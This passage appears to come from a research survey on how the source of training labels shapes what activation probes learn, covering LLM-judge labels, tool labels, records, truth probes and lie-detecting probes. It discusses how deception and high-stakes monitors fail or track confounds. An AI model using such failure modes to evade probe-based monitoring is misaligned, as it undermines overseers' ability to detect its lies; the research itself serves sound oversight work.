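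Two further tests made the errors easy to copy. In the first, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. In the second, the linear-probe experiment with mixed errors, the supervisor could use only the first 300 numbers of each activation, while the student could use all of them. Adding random errors to the supervisor's labels did little harm. The student removed those errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added.

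Later theory accounts for this pattern. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that a strong student's gain over its weak teacher grows with the disagreement between them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes another 2024 result, that the gain arises when the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can learn easy features from its teacher and rely on its own earlier training for features the teacher can't capture.

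Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula that covers linear probes on frozen activations, for squared error and unlimited data. Let e be the difference between the teacher's labels and the truth. Split it into a part e₁ that a linear function of the activations can reproduce and a remainder e₂ that it can't. Then

teacher's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

probe's error = ‖e₁‖² + A

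where ‖·‖² is the mean square over all inputs and A is the error that the probe would have with perfect labels. The probe inherits e₁ in full and filters out e₂ completely, so it beats its teacher exactly when ‖e₂‖² is larger than A.

Suppose the teacher's error is 0.10 and A is 0.05. If the activations can reproduce 0.02 of the teacher's error, the probe's error is 0.07, which is lower than the teacher's. If they can reproduce 0.08 of it, the probe's error is 0.13. The teacher is equally accurate in both cases, so we can't tell from its accuracy alone whether a probe will improve on it.

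A change in the data can also remove the advantage. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models often did worse than their weak supervisors when the data shifted. This matters for deception probes because researchers usually train them on staged examples and want to use them on ordinary conversations.

### When a probe can correct its teacher

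A probe can be more accurate than its labels only if the label errors are hard to predict from the activations. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but this trend may not last. The paper warns that its students weren't specifically trained to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgments. An LLM judge that resembles the probed model may cause the same problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the students' gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the teacher and student know different things. A judge with the same blind spots as the probed model has less to contribute, and its mistakes may be easier for a probe to reproduce.

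The model also needs a prominent representation of the target property. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that has a model label data on its own by searching for labels that are consistent with each other. When the "better" of two poems was secretly the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. A probe trained on labels could learn this preference, but only from the labels, so it would have no basis for correcting their systematic errors.

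Even when a model represents a property, a method meant to detect it can pick up a more prominent one instead. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on simple statements about which number is larger, hoping it would generalize to harder questions. They tested it alongside several methods that use no labels. In one test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead. None of the methods was reliable across the tests.

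Finally, the probe needs easy cases with trustworthy labels, from which it can generalise to harder ones. Correct labels on easy cases aren't always enough. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles did no better on hard puzzles than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did slightly worse. The ally trials in Jayabahu's game were also easy cases with correct labels, but they didn't determine which property a probe would track on the rival trials.

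### Who checks the easy cases?

Calling a case easy implies that its label is right. The researchers could safely assume this for the quirky models because they had the correct answers and had trained each model to give them when Alice's name was in the prompt. People can also check small sums and the capitals of well-known regions. It is much less clear what an easy case of lying would be.

The Aldermere denial looks like a lie, but if the model treats the exchange as fiction, as Smith and colleagues suspect in similar cases, the label "lie" is wrong even if the labeler is sure of it. Keeping only the cases where a judge is most confident doesn't solve this, because a judge who relies on secrecy instructions may be most confident where those instructions are most explicit.

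Mallen and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives false answers only where nobody can check. The labels on all the easy cases would then give the correct answers, but it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence that the model was answering truthfully.

You can't tell from unlabeled data whether a probe is more accurate than its teacher. Li and Cai prove this with two cases in which the inputs, the teacher's labels and the trained student are identical but the correct answers differ. The student fails to reproduce part of the teacher's labels. In one case that part was correct, and the student's squared error is 1 higher than the teacher's, while in the other it was wrong, and the student's error is 3 lower.

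A set of clean labels would distinguish the two cases. The set might not need to be large, because the number of labels needed depends on how close the comparison is, not on the thousands of dimensions in an activation. But clean labels for a model's beliefs would have to come from another teacher.

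## What does a probe learn from labels made by a tool or another model?

The easiest way to label text is to run an existing tool over it. A part-of-speech tagger marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A parser adds the grammatical structure, and a sentiment or toxicity classifier gives the whole text a score. Nobody has to read the text, so the labels can cover millions of words.

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, trained a small classifier to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the vector that a trained translation model produced for it. They had labels from freely available taggers for Arabic, German, French and Czech, but reference annotations for only Arabic and German.

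The classifier matched the taggers' labels more often than the reference annotations. For an Arabic-to-English model, it matched 89.6% of the taggers' labels and 80.3% of the reference annotations. One possible reason is that a tagger's mistakes follow regular patterns, which a classifier can learn along with the grammar. But the two sets also differed in size and text, and the taggers' labels covered the same talks that the translation model had trained on. When the model built its word vectors from characters, which helps most with unfamiliar words, the figures rose to 95.4% and 93.7%. The tagger's error patterns presumably didn't change, so most of the original gap probably came from unfamiliar words in the reference text.

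Turning a tool's scores into labels also requires a cutoff. Suppose a toxicity classifier scores text from 0 to 1, and a researcher labels everything above 0.5 toxic. An insult that scores 0.45 then counts as clean, while a friendly remark with a swear word may count as toxic. Swearing becomes a confound with a large Δc, and the probe responds to it.

For properties such as harmfulness, researchers now mostly use a language model to label examples. They can describe the property to the model in ordinary words, and the same model can also write the examples.

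### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a language model for both jobs. They wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o generated pairs of situations. In one pair, a chemical plant near a coastal town dumps waste into the sea, and a school composting project loses its volunteers. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as possible apart from the stakes.

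GPT-4o also rated each message from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues labeled messages rated 1 to 3 as low-stakes and those rated 8 to 10 as high-stakes. They discarded everything in between and anything that GPT-4o rated with low confidence. They then trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on the remaining messages, about 8,000 in total.

They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including chatbot conversations, doctors' notes and social media posts. The mean AUROC was 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on new messages from GPT-4o. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%.

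GPT-4o also labeled the outside datasets, and the researchers again removed the middle of the scale. The 0.916 therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o on cases it rated clearly high or low. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular interpretation of "high-stakes". As a check, team members rated samples by hand, with two people rating each item. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 86.7% of the time, but matched each other's only 77.6%.

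Independent disagreements with GPT-4o would explain why the raters agreed with it more than with each other. If two raters each disagree with GPT-4o on 13.3% of items, independently of one another, they agree with each other when both match GPT-4o or both differ from it. This happens with probability 0.867² + 0.133² ≈ 0.77, almost exactly the observed figure. If the raters had shared an idea of high stakes that GPT-4o lacked, they would have agreed with each other more often.

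The check shows no sign of a systematic gap between GPT-4o and the raters. But it is weak evidence because the samples were small, the raters had worked on the study, and ambiguous cases had already been removed. Agreement was lowest on a set of prompts written to provoke harmful replies, many of which require cultural knowledge. On those prompts, the raters agreed with GPT-4o 75% of the time and with each other 58%.

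The wording of GPT-4o's messages also hinted at their labels. McKenzie and colleagues removed the messages with the most telling words, but a classifier that only counted words could still sort the training messages with 88.9% accuracy. Words like "crisis" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, and "minor" and "whiskers" to low stakes. The probe did much better on the outside datasets than a classifier based on word statistics, so it had learned more than vocabulary. But it classified a message as high-stakes when the writer had gone through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and the classification changed when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

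### Whose definition does the probe learn?

GPT-4o was instructed to judge whether a situation is high-stakes and to "use your prior knowledge". The instructions don't define "high-stakes", so the probe is trained on labels that reflect GPT-4o's own definition.

A written definition gives the researcher more control, but the labels can depend heavily on how the definition is phrased. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of the instructions for judging whether a reply is harmful. The share of replies that a single judge model labeled harmful varied by up to 24.2 percentage points across the versions. A probe trained on labels from any one version could score well on held-out labels from that version, but the score wouldn't show that another phrasing would have produced a different probe.

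Worked examples in the instructions can also change the labels. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. The instructions contained four examples with verdicts. When three were "yes" and one was "no", the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers in one dataset, while a consensus of human annotators accepted 56.5%. It wrongly accepted 66 answers out of 200 and wrongly rejected 7. When three were "no" and one was "yes", it accepted 58.0%, close to the human rate. Each mix was tested with only one set of examples, so the lack of an effect from the mostly "no" examples needs more testing.

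These wrongly accepted answers would harm a probe most if most of them shared a recognisable feature, such as fluency.

Some judges also ignore the definition they are given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed a verdict when the supplied definition of safety differed from their own prior. Those priors differ between models. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku rated most responses in one category unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Other judges didn't apply this standard. A researcher could therefore write a permissive definition, get labels that follow a strict one, and train a strict probe without noticing.

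### Labels from a web search

When a label depends on facts that can be looked up, a judge model can check them instead of relying only on the text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag fabricated entities, such as names, dates and citations, as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, marked each entity in long answers and labeled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Each token in an entity was given that entity's label.

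Obeso and colleagues counted claims labeled "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. They also instructed Claude to be skeptical of very specific or obscure claims. A true but obscure fact that no web page confirms therefore gets the same label as an invented one, and a model is likely to represent obscurity.

A human annotator, working independently, agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. The researchers also tested Claude on 100 passages reworded from Wikipedia, into which they had inserted 904 errors. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Claude may do worse on ordinary answers, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

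On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. The comparison method, semantic entropy, which has the model write several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, had an AUROC of 0.71. A version of the probe that also trained small additions to the language model's weights reached 0.90.

We can estimate how high a perfect probe would score on these labels. Every inserted error that Claude marked at all got the right label, so the mislabeled entities in that test were all true ones that Claude had flagged. Suppose Claude also flags a random 15.8% of true entities in ordinary answers. If half of all entities are fabricated, α is about 0.14 and a perfect probe would score 0.93. If only a quarter are fabricated, α is about 0.32 and a perfect probe would score 0.84. The linear probe scored 0.87, so in that case it would have to be predicting some of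 Claude's false alarms. A perfect probe would score 0.87 if about 30% of entities were fabricated.

Other evidence suggests that the probes learned more than Claude's habits. They separated correct from incorrect answers to math problems with an AUROC of 0.86, although their training data contained no math problems of this kind. A probe that had only learned to mark obscure facts as doubtful presumably could not do this.

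### States that leave no trace in the text

A web search can show that a date is wrong, but not whether the model knew the right one. Suppose a model gives wrong founding dates for two companies but knows the correct date only for the first. The two replies read alike, and Claude would label both dates "Not Supported". The model's activations may differ between the two, but the probe isn't trained to distinguish them because their labels are the same.

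Obeso and colleagues also ran their probes on text that other models had written. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the probed model's own text. A probe on Llama has no access to what happened inside Gemma when Gemma wrote an answer, and can use only Llama's activations as it reads that answer. This suggests that the probes mostly detect whether a claim looks false to the model reading it. If so, they would miss any state that exists only in the model making the claim up. (These were the versions with small additions to the model's weights, so a plain linear probe might behave differently.)

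McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's stakes ratings with how often Llama 3.3 70B behaved deceptively in several published tests. Deception rose with the rated stakes in two tests, showed no clear relation to them in two others, including MASK, and fell in a test about disclosing a possible violation to an auditor. On MASK, the ratings tracked whether a prompt put pressure on the model much better than they tracked whether the model then lied. GPT-4o could detect the pressure from the prompt. It would probably also rate the journalist's question to Aldermere as high-stakes whether the spokesperson went on to deny the lead or admit it.

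Giving the judge the model's written reasoning provides more text to go on, but the resulting labels are only as good as that reasoning.

### When the writer and the judge share mistakes

If GPT-4o fails to recognise a type of situation as dangerous, it won't write high-stakes examples of that type or label any as high-stakes in the test data. The probe then misses that type entirely, but its test score doesn't drop.

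Using a different model as the judge helps less when both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to do this, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have correlation ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The ten judges therefore carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Different kinds of judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared decision models with language models that write out their verdicts, and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the labels.

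Labels made by a model also limit what a second stage of monitoring can fix. McKenzie and colleagues propose sending a language model the cases where a probe is least certain, and this raised the AUROC in most of their tests. But they compute the AUROC from GPT-4o's labels, so a second model that makes the same mistakes as GPT-4o would appear to improve the system without correcting them.

However, a model can have different gaps when it writes examples than when it labels them. One of the six outside datasets consists of conversations in which a model uses software tools. Giving out a stock price is routine in most settings but can be high-stakes at a company that provides real-time trading information. The probes missed many cases in this dataset that GPT-4o had labeled high-stakes, apparently because GPT-4o hadn't written enough similar examples for the training data.

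### How many generated examples does a probe need?

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) studied three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations on request, so each label records the class the model was asked to write. The probes ran on Gemma-3-27B and were trained on 10 to 590 examples. Checkervarty treats each of the fourteen test sets as one kind of conversation. For instruction following, for example, one kind involves unjustified refusals and another involves replies that contradict a document the user supplied.

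The half-gain size is the number of training examples a probe needs to reach half of its eventual improvement. Overall, probes for instruction following needed about seven times as many examples as probes for the other two targets. But when the training examples were all the same kind as the test examples, probes for the three targets needed similar numbers. The table gives medians, and its last three rows are for generated examples.

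| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, all fitted curves | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| Half-gain size, training on the tested kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Mixed examples needed to match one of the tested kind | about 1 | about 2 | about 5 |
| AUROC of a probe trained on one kind, tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A probe for high-stakes situations that has learned one kind of conversation can already handle the rest. Instruction following needs examples of each kind, because an example of an unjustified refusal teaches a probe little about contradicted documents. Checkervarty estimates that this lack of coverage accounts for 79% of the difference between instruction following and the other two targets on generated examples and 66% on real ones, both on a log scale.

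The study turns this into a rule for planning a dataset. Let K be the number of kinds and T the AUROC in the last row. The number of mixed examples needed to match one example of the right kind is then roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If training on one kind transfers perfectly to all the others, T and R are both 1. If it doesn't transfer at all, T is 0.5 and R is K. For instruction following, with six kinds and T = 0.80, the rule gives 3, while the measured median was about 5. The rule is a rough guide: it came within a factor of two of the measured value for eight of the thirteen kinds tested with generated examples. The study covered only three targets, so we also don't know how far the pattern extends.

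The source of the examples affects the best score a probe reaches, while coverage affects how quickly it gets there. With real examples of the right kind, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. With generated examples they levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more generated examples didn't close the gap. In one case, where Llama 3.3 70B wrote instruction-following examples from a short general description, the mean AUROC fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590. We would expect this if the generated text has a systematic quirk.

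The test labels for high-stakes situations are GPT-4o ratings from McKenzie and colleagues. The 22 examples in the table are therefore enough to get a probe halfway to its best agreement with GPT-4o. Detecting high stakes as people understand them may take a different number.

### When a copy of the judge is enough

When the target is a property of the text, a probe that copies the judge may be enough. Suppose a company wants GPT-4o to check every conversation for signs of high stakes but can't afford it. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe uses about a millionth of the computing of a medium-sized language model, because the monitored model has already produced the activations. Since the company accepts GPT-4o's labels, errors included, it should measure how well the probe agrees with GPT-4o on the company's own conversations. It can also use some of those conversations for training.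 In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, adding just 32 labeled examples from the target dataset improved the probes.

For some properties, judges' labels also closely match people's. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a human annotator checked 500 responses that GPT-5-mini had labeled harmful or clean, and agreed with 90.6% of the labels. A probe that reproduced those labels well would be a useful harm detector.

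A probe or model trained on another model's labels can be less accurate than that model, and how often the two agree doesn't measure the difference. *How2Everything* (2026) trained a small language model, not a probe, on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts about whether how-to instructions contained a failure. On a set that people had also labeled, the small model agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time but with the majority of the human annotators only 80.5% of the time. The second figure is the relevant one for anyone who wants to know whether the instructions work rather than how GPT-5 would label them.

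Where people's judgments vary, a model's labels can be unreliable for training a probe, even when they describe properties of the text. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, asked five models with up to 14 billion parameters which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. On one widely used dataset, the models matched people's preferences 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Probes trained on 500 human labels reached 57% to 62%, and human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time on this dataset. The models' poor performance was specific to the dataset, since the largest model matched 90% of the labels in another.

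*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found something similar in a 24-billion-parameter model used as a judge. A probe trained on the model's activations with 3,349 human labels predicted human preferences with 75.3% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for the judge's own verdicts. The activations contained information about people's preferences that the verdicts left out, so a probe trained on those verdicts would have learned from less accurate labels than necessary. Better labels were available in both studies because a person can read two replies and say which one they prefer.

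## What do labels from independent records show about a model?

Independent records contain facts that people establish without consulting the probed model. They include lists of true and false statements, tables of coordinates and dates, the position on a game board after a given series of moves, and logs of the commands that a software agent ran. For example, people can use an atlas to check whether Tripoli is in Libya, without asking a judge.

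Records contain mistakes too, but a typing error in a list of capitals is unrelated to the mistakes of the probed model or an LLM judge. Most of these errors will therefore be hard to predict from the activations. Records also make it easier to remove a confound, because the counterexamples get correct labels. When Marks and Tegmark wrote false statements about cities, they sampled the wrong countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true statements. A probe then couldn't do well just by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

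Independent records describe the world, so labels based on them may not match what the model believes. Suppose Aldermere were a real company whose laboratory had found lead, but the spokesperson's instructions didn't mention it. The denial would be labeled false based on the laboratory's records, even though the model would have no reason to doubt it.

### Facts that the model gets wrong

For a probe meant to detect belief, labels from an independent record are wrong whenever the model is mistaken. If the model has no idea whether a statement is true, the label carries no information about what it believes, and these examples mostly add noise to the training data. Misconceptions do more damage because they cause systematic errors. A model that has absorbed a popular myth treats it as true, while the record labels it false, and myths share features a probe could learn, such as how often people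 repeat them.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, covers many common misconceptions. Some of its answers can go out of date, and others were never a matter of record. One question asks which countries work longer hours than Mexico, and the answer may change with next year's statistics. Another asks whether the model is conscious. A third asks the model to name a belief it holds that people find controversial, and "I have no comment" is one of the options. For questions like the last two, an answer key can only reflect what its writers think an assistant ought to reply.

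A probe trained on records can also give correct answers by reversing the model's errors. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to forecasting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who always gets them backwards. The forecasts are accurate, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs. If a model reliably took a certain class of false statements to be true, and its activations marked that class, training on records would reward a probe for reversing the model's judgment of those statements. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that a probe's output counts as the model's belief only if the model uses the information in the appropriate way.

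### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early and influential set of truth probes. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, from animals to inventions, about half of them true. They ran each statement through Meta's OPT-6.7b and trained a small neural network on the activations. To check whether the probe generalized across topics, they trained it on five and tested it on the sixth.

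Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added a set of statements about capitals. They kept the best of ten probes each time. On the last layer, accuracy ranged from 72% for animals and companies to 97% for capitals, which overlap heavily with the cities in the training data. They then inserted "not" into the test statements. The table gives the range of accuracies over three layers.

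| Test statements | Training on plain statements | After adding negations from another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | |
| The same, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | |
| The same, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe with no information about negated statements would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 37% means the probe had learned something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

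Marks and Tegmark measured how strongly the truth of a statement correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives to its wording, and the correlation reversed under negation. It was 0.85 for plain statements about the locations of cities and 0.95 for those about the meanings of Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated statements. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation with truth would reverse in the same way for a feature that tracks close association, such as the link between Paris and France.

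As a remedy, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites. Probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities did better on negated statements about Spanish words than probes trained on plain statements alone. In the larger models, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. A separate test with nonfactual text also suggested that the models represent more than how likely a text is.

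Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why the remedy works. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

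If every training statement is plain, p is always 1 and a difference-in-means probe has the direction 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements, the true and false means differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between their mean probe scores is the dot product of these two vectors, 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). If t_P is longer than t_G, this gap is negative, and the probe mostly ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the training set has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, with half of each true, the t_P terms cancel and the probe's direction is 2t_G.

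The same formula may explain why adding negations helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. They added about 550 negations to some 16,000 plain statements, so roughly 3% of the statements were negated. When a share q is negated, the difference in means is 2(t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P), so t_P would keep about 93% of its weight. This is only a rough guide, because their probes were small neural networks and they used a different model and later layers.

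Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers. On LLaMA3-8B, logistic regression was 94.6% accurate on topics it hadn't seen, and a difference-in-means probe was 92.2% accurate. Their own method, which uses the general direction t_G and adjusts the threshold for negation, was 93.9% accurate. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on German translations.

After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The model therefore has features that correlate with truth within a single subject. Even an accurate list of facts about one subject can't distinguish these features from truth in general, which is why Bürger and colleagues balance their training data across topics.

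They also tested the probes on role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent trying to sell a house with hidden termites. One of the researchers sorted 208 replies by hand and found 49 unambiguous lies and 55 unambiguously truthful answers. On these 104, their method was 94% accurate and logistic regression 79%. Every prompt contained the facts, so any false reply also contradicted what the model had been given. The result is encouraging for detecting falsehoods, but the test can't show whether the probe responds specifically to lying.

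Training a probe on negations rules out one alternative to truth, but Levinstein and Herrmann list many that remain. A probe might detect that a statement is true and commonly believed, true and easy to verify online, or true and in the style of Wikipedia. These alternatives are hard to rule out because researchers need statements whose truth they are sure of, and most such statements are well known and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

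Wrong labels would favor some of these alternatives, just as they favor the human simulator. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's set of scientific facts includes the statement that humans have five senses, which appears in many textbooks but is debatable at best.

### When a probe and the model's answer disagree

Truth probes are often more accurate than the answers of the models they read, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that models say things they "know" to be false. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this interpretation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For each question, they compared the answer the model rated more probable with the answer favored by a linear probe trained on question-and-answer pairs with known correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is for a weighted average of the model's and the probe's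 probabilities, with a tuned weight, and a dash means that this average was no better than the probe alone.

| Questions | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions from web searches | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science exam questions | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| True and false factual claims | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
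| | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model's answer each were. If the model hides what it knows, we would expect many cases in which the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deception" but don't claim that the models intend anything. It was rare on the first two sets of questions and more common on the factual claims, but there the probe also made many errors.

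Most disagreements had other explanations. Often the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe's confidence was low. The probe's confidence matched its accuracy much better than the model's did, as expected, since the probe had trained on many labeled examples and the model had been given none. In other cases, the probe and the model were better on different questions, so combining them helped, most of all on the science questions.

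Fine-tuning results support the view that much of the probe's advantage comes from its training. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points, and less accurate on the third, by 1.7 points.

These models are small by current standards, and the study used only one prompt format for each experiment. On the factual claims, the models' answers were barely better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt could substantially change the pattern of disagreements. Current models may also conceal more. But whatever the model's size, a probe trained on records can contradict the model's answer simply because it learned something about the task from those records. A disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a lie unless we also know that the model had the right answer.

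### A correct record in the wrong terms

Even an accurate record can describe the world in terms the model doesn't use. A clear example comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip any opposing discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of tiles. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

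A short program can reconstruct the board from the moves, so the labels were exact. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 tiles as black, white or empty. Their linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% for linear probes trained on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board at all, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

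Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same boards but labeled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the current player, which alternates between Black and White. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
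| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | | 0.4% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly the same accuracy with the new labels. It points out that these labels suit the model because finding a legal move depends on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's, whatever their colors.

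Suppose a model adds a vector v to its activations for each of the current player's discs and subtracts v for each of the opponent's. Black discs then get +v on Black's turns and −v on White's turns. These roughly cancel over a whole game, so the difference in means between black and white discs contains almost nothing of v. A probe trained only on Black's turns would identify colors correctly on those turns but reverse them on White's turns, much as a truth probe trained on plain statements reverses on negated ones.

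The size of the error fits this explanation. Li and colleagues note that always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time, so about 47% of tiles hold a disc. A probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the color of the others at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of tiles, close to both linear results for black and white.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses the directions they found. They pushed its activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the push.

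A probe's low score on a correct record is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Nobody can be sure in advance that a language model represents statements as "true" or "false". Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" along the opposite one. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both separated along a common direction. The Aldermere model might represent something closer to "public" and "secret" than to "true" and "false".

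### Keeping only what the model knows

The usual way to make a record match a model's beliefs more closely is to keep only the facts the model knows. Marks and Tegmark chose facts their models were very likely to know. They used cities with more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries, and left out any that shared a name with another city on the list.

A stricter filter tests the model on each item. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie-detecting probes on Liars' Bench, a dataset with such a filter. In the part used for training, a reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Each of the four models in the audit has around 450 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement.

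This removes most cases of ignorance and misconception, but some lucky guesses get through. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of yes/no questions and guesses the rest. With one attempt at each question, it answers 80% correctly, and a quarter of those correct answers are guesses. Asking each question five times and requiring five correct answers would reduce that share to about 2%, but only if the model guesses afresh each time. Repeated sampling helps less if the model tends to give the same guess again.

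Guessing the same answer every time can also create a confound. Suppose the set contains 500 true and 500 false statements, the model is again unsure about 40% of each, and it answers "true" whenever it is unsure. All 500 true statements pass the filter, including the 200 it is unsure about, but the only false statements that pass are the 300 it is sure about. Uncertainty is now associated with the label "true", with a Δc of 0.4, although every label is correct and the original set was balanced. A probe trained on the filtered set would partly learn to detect uncertainty. Balancing the number of true and false statements afterwards wouldn't help, because all the statements the model is unsure about would still be true ones.

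The filter also skews the remaining items toward facts that appear often in the model's training data, because the model is most likely to know those. These are again the facts that people commonly believe and can easily check. The filter discards every case in which the model is confidently wrong, and only those cases could show whether a probe follows the model's belief or the fact. For plain statements, the remaining items have the same ambiguity as Alice's prompts in the quirky models, because the record and the model's ordinary answer always agree.

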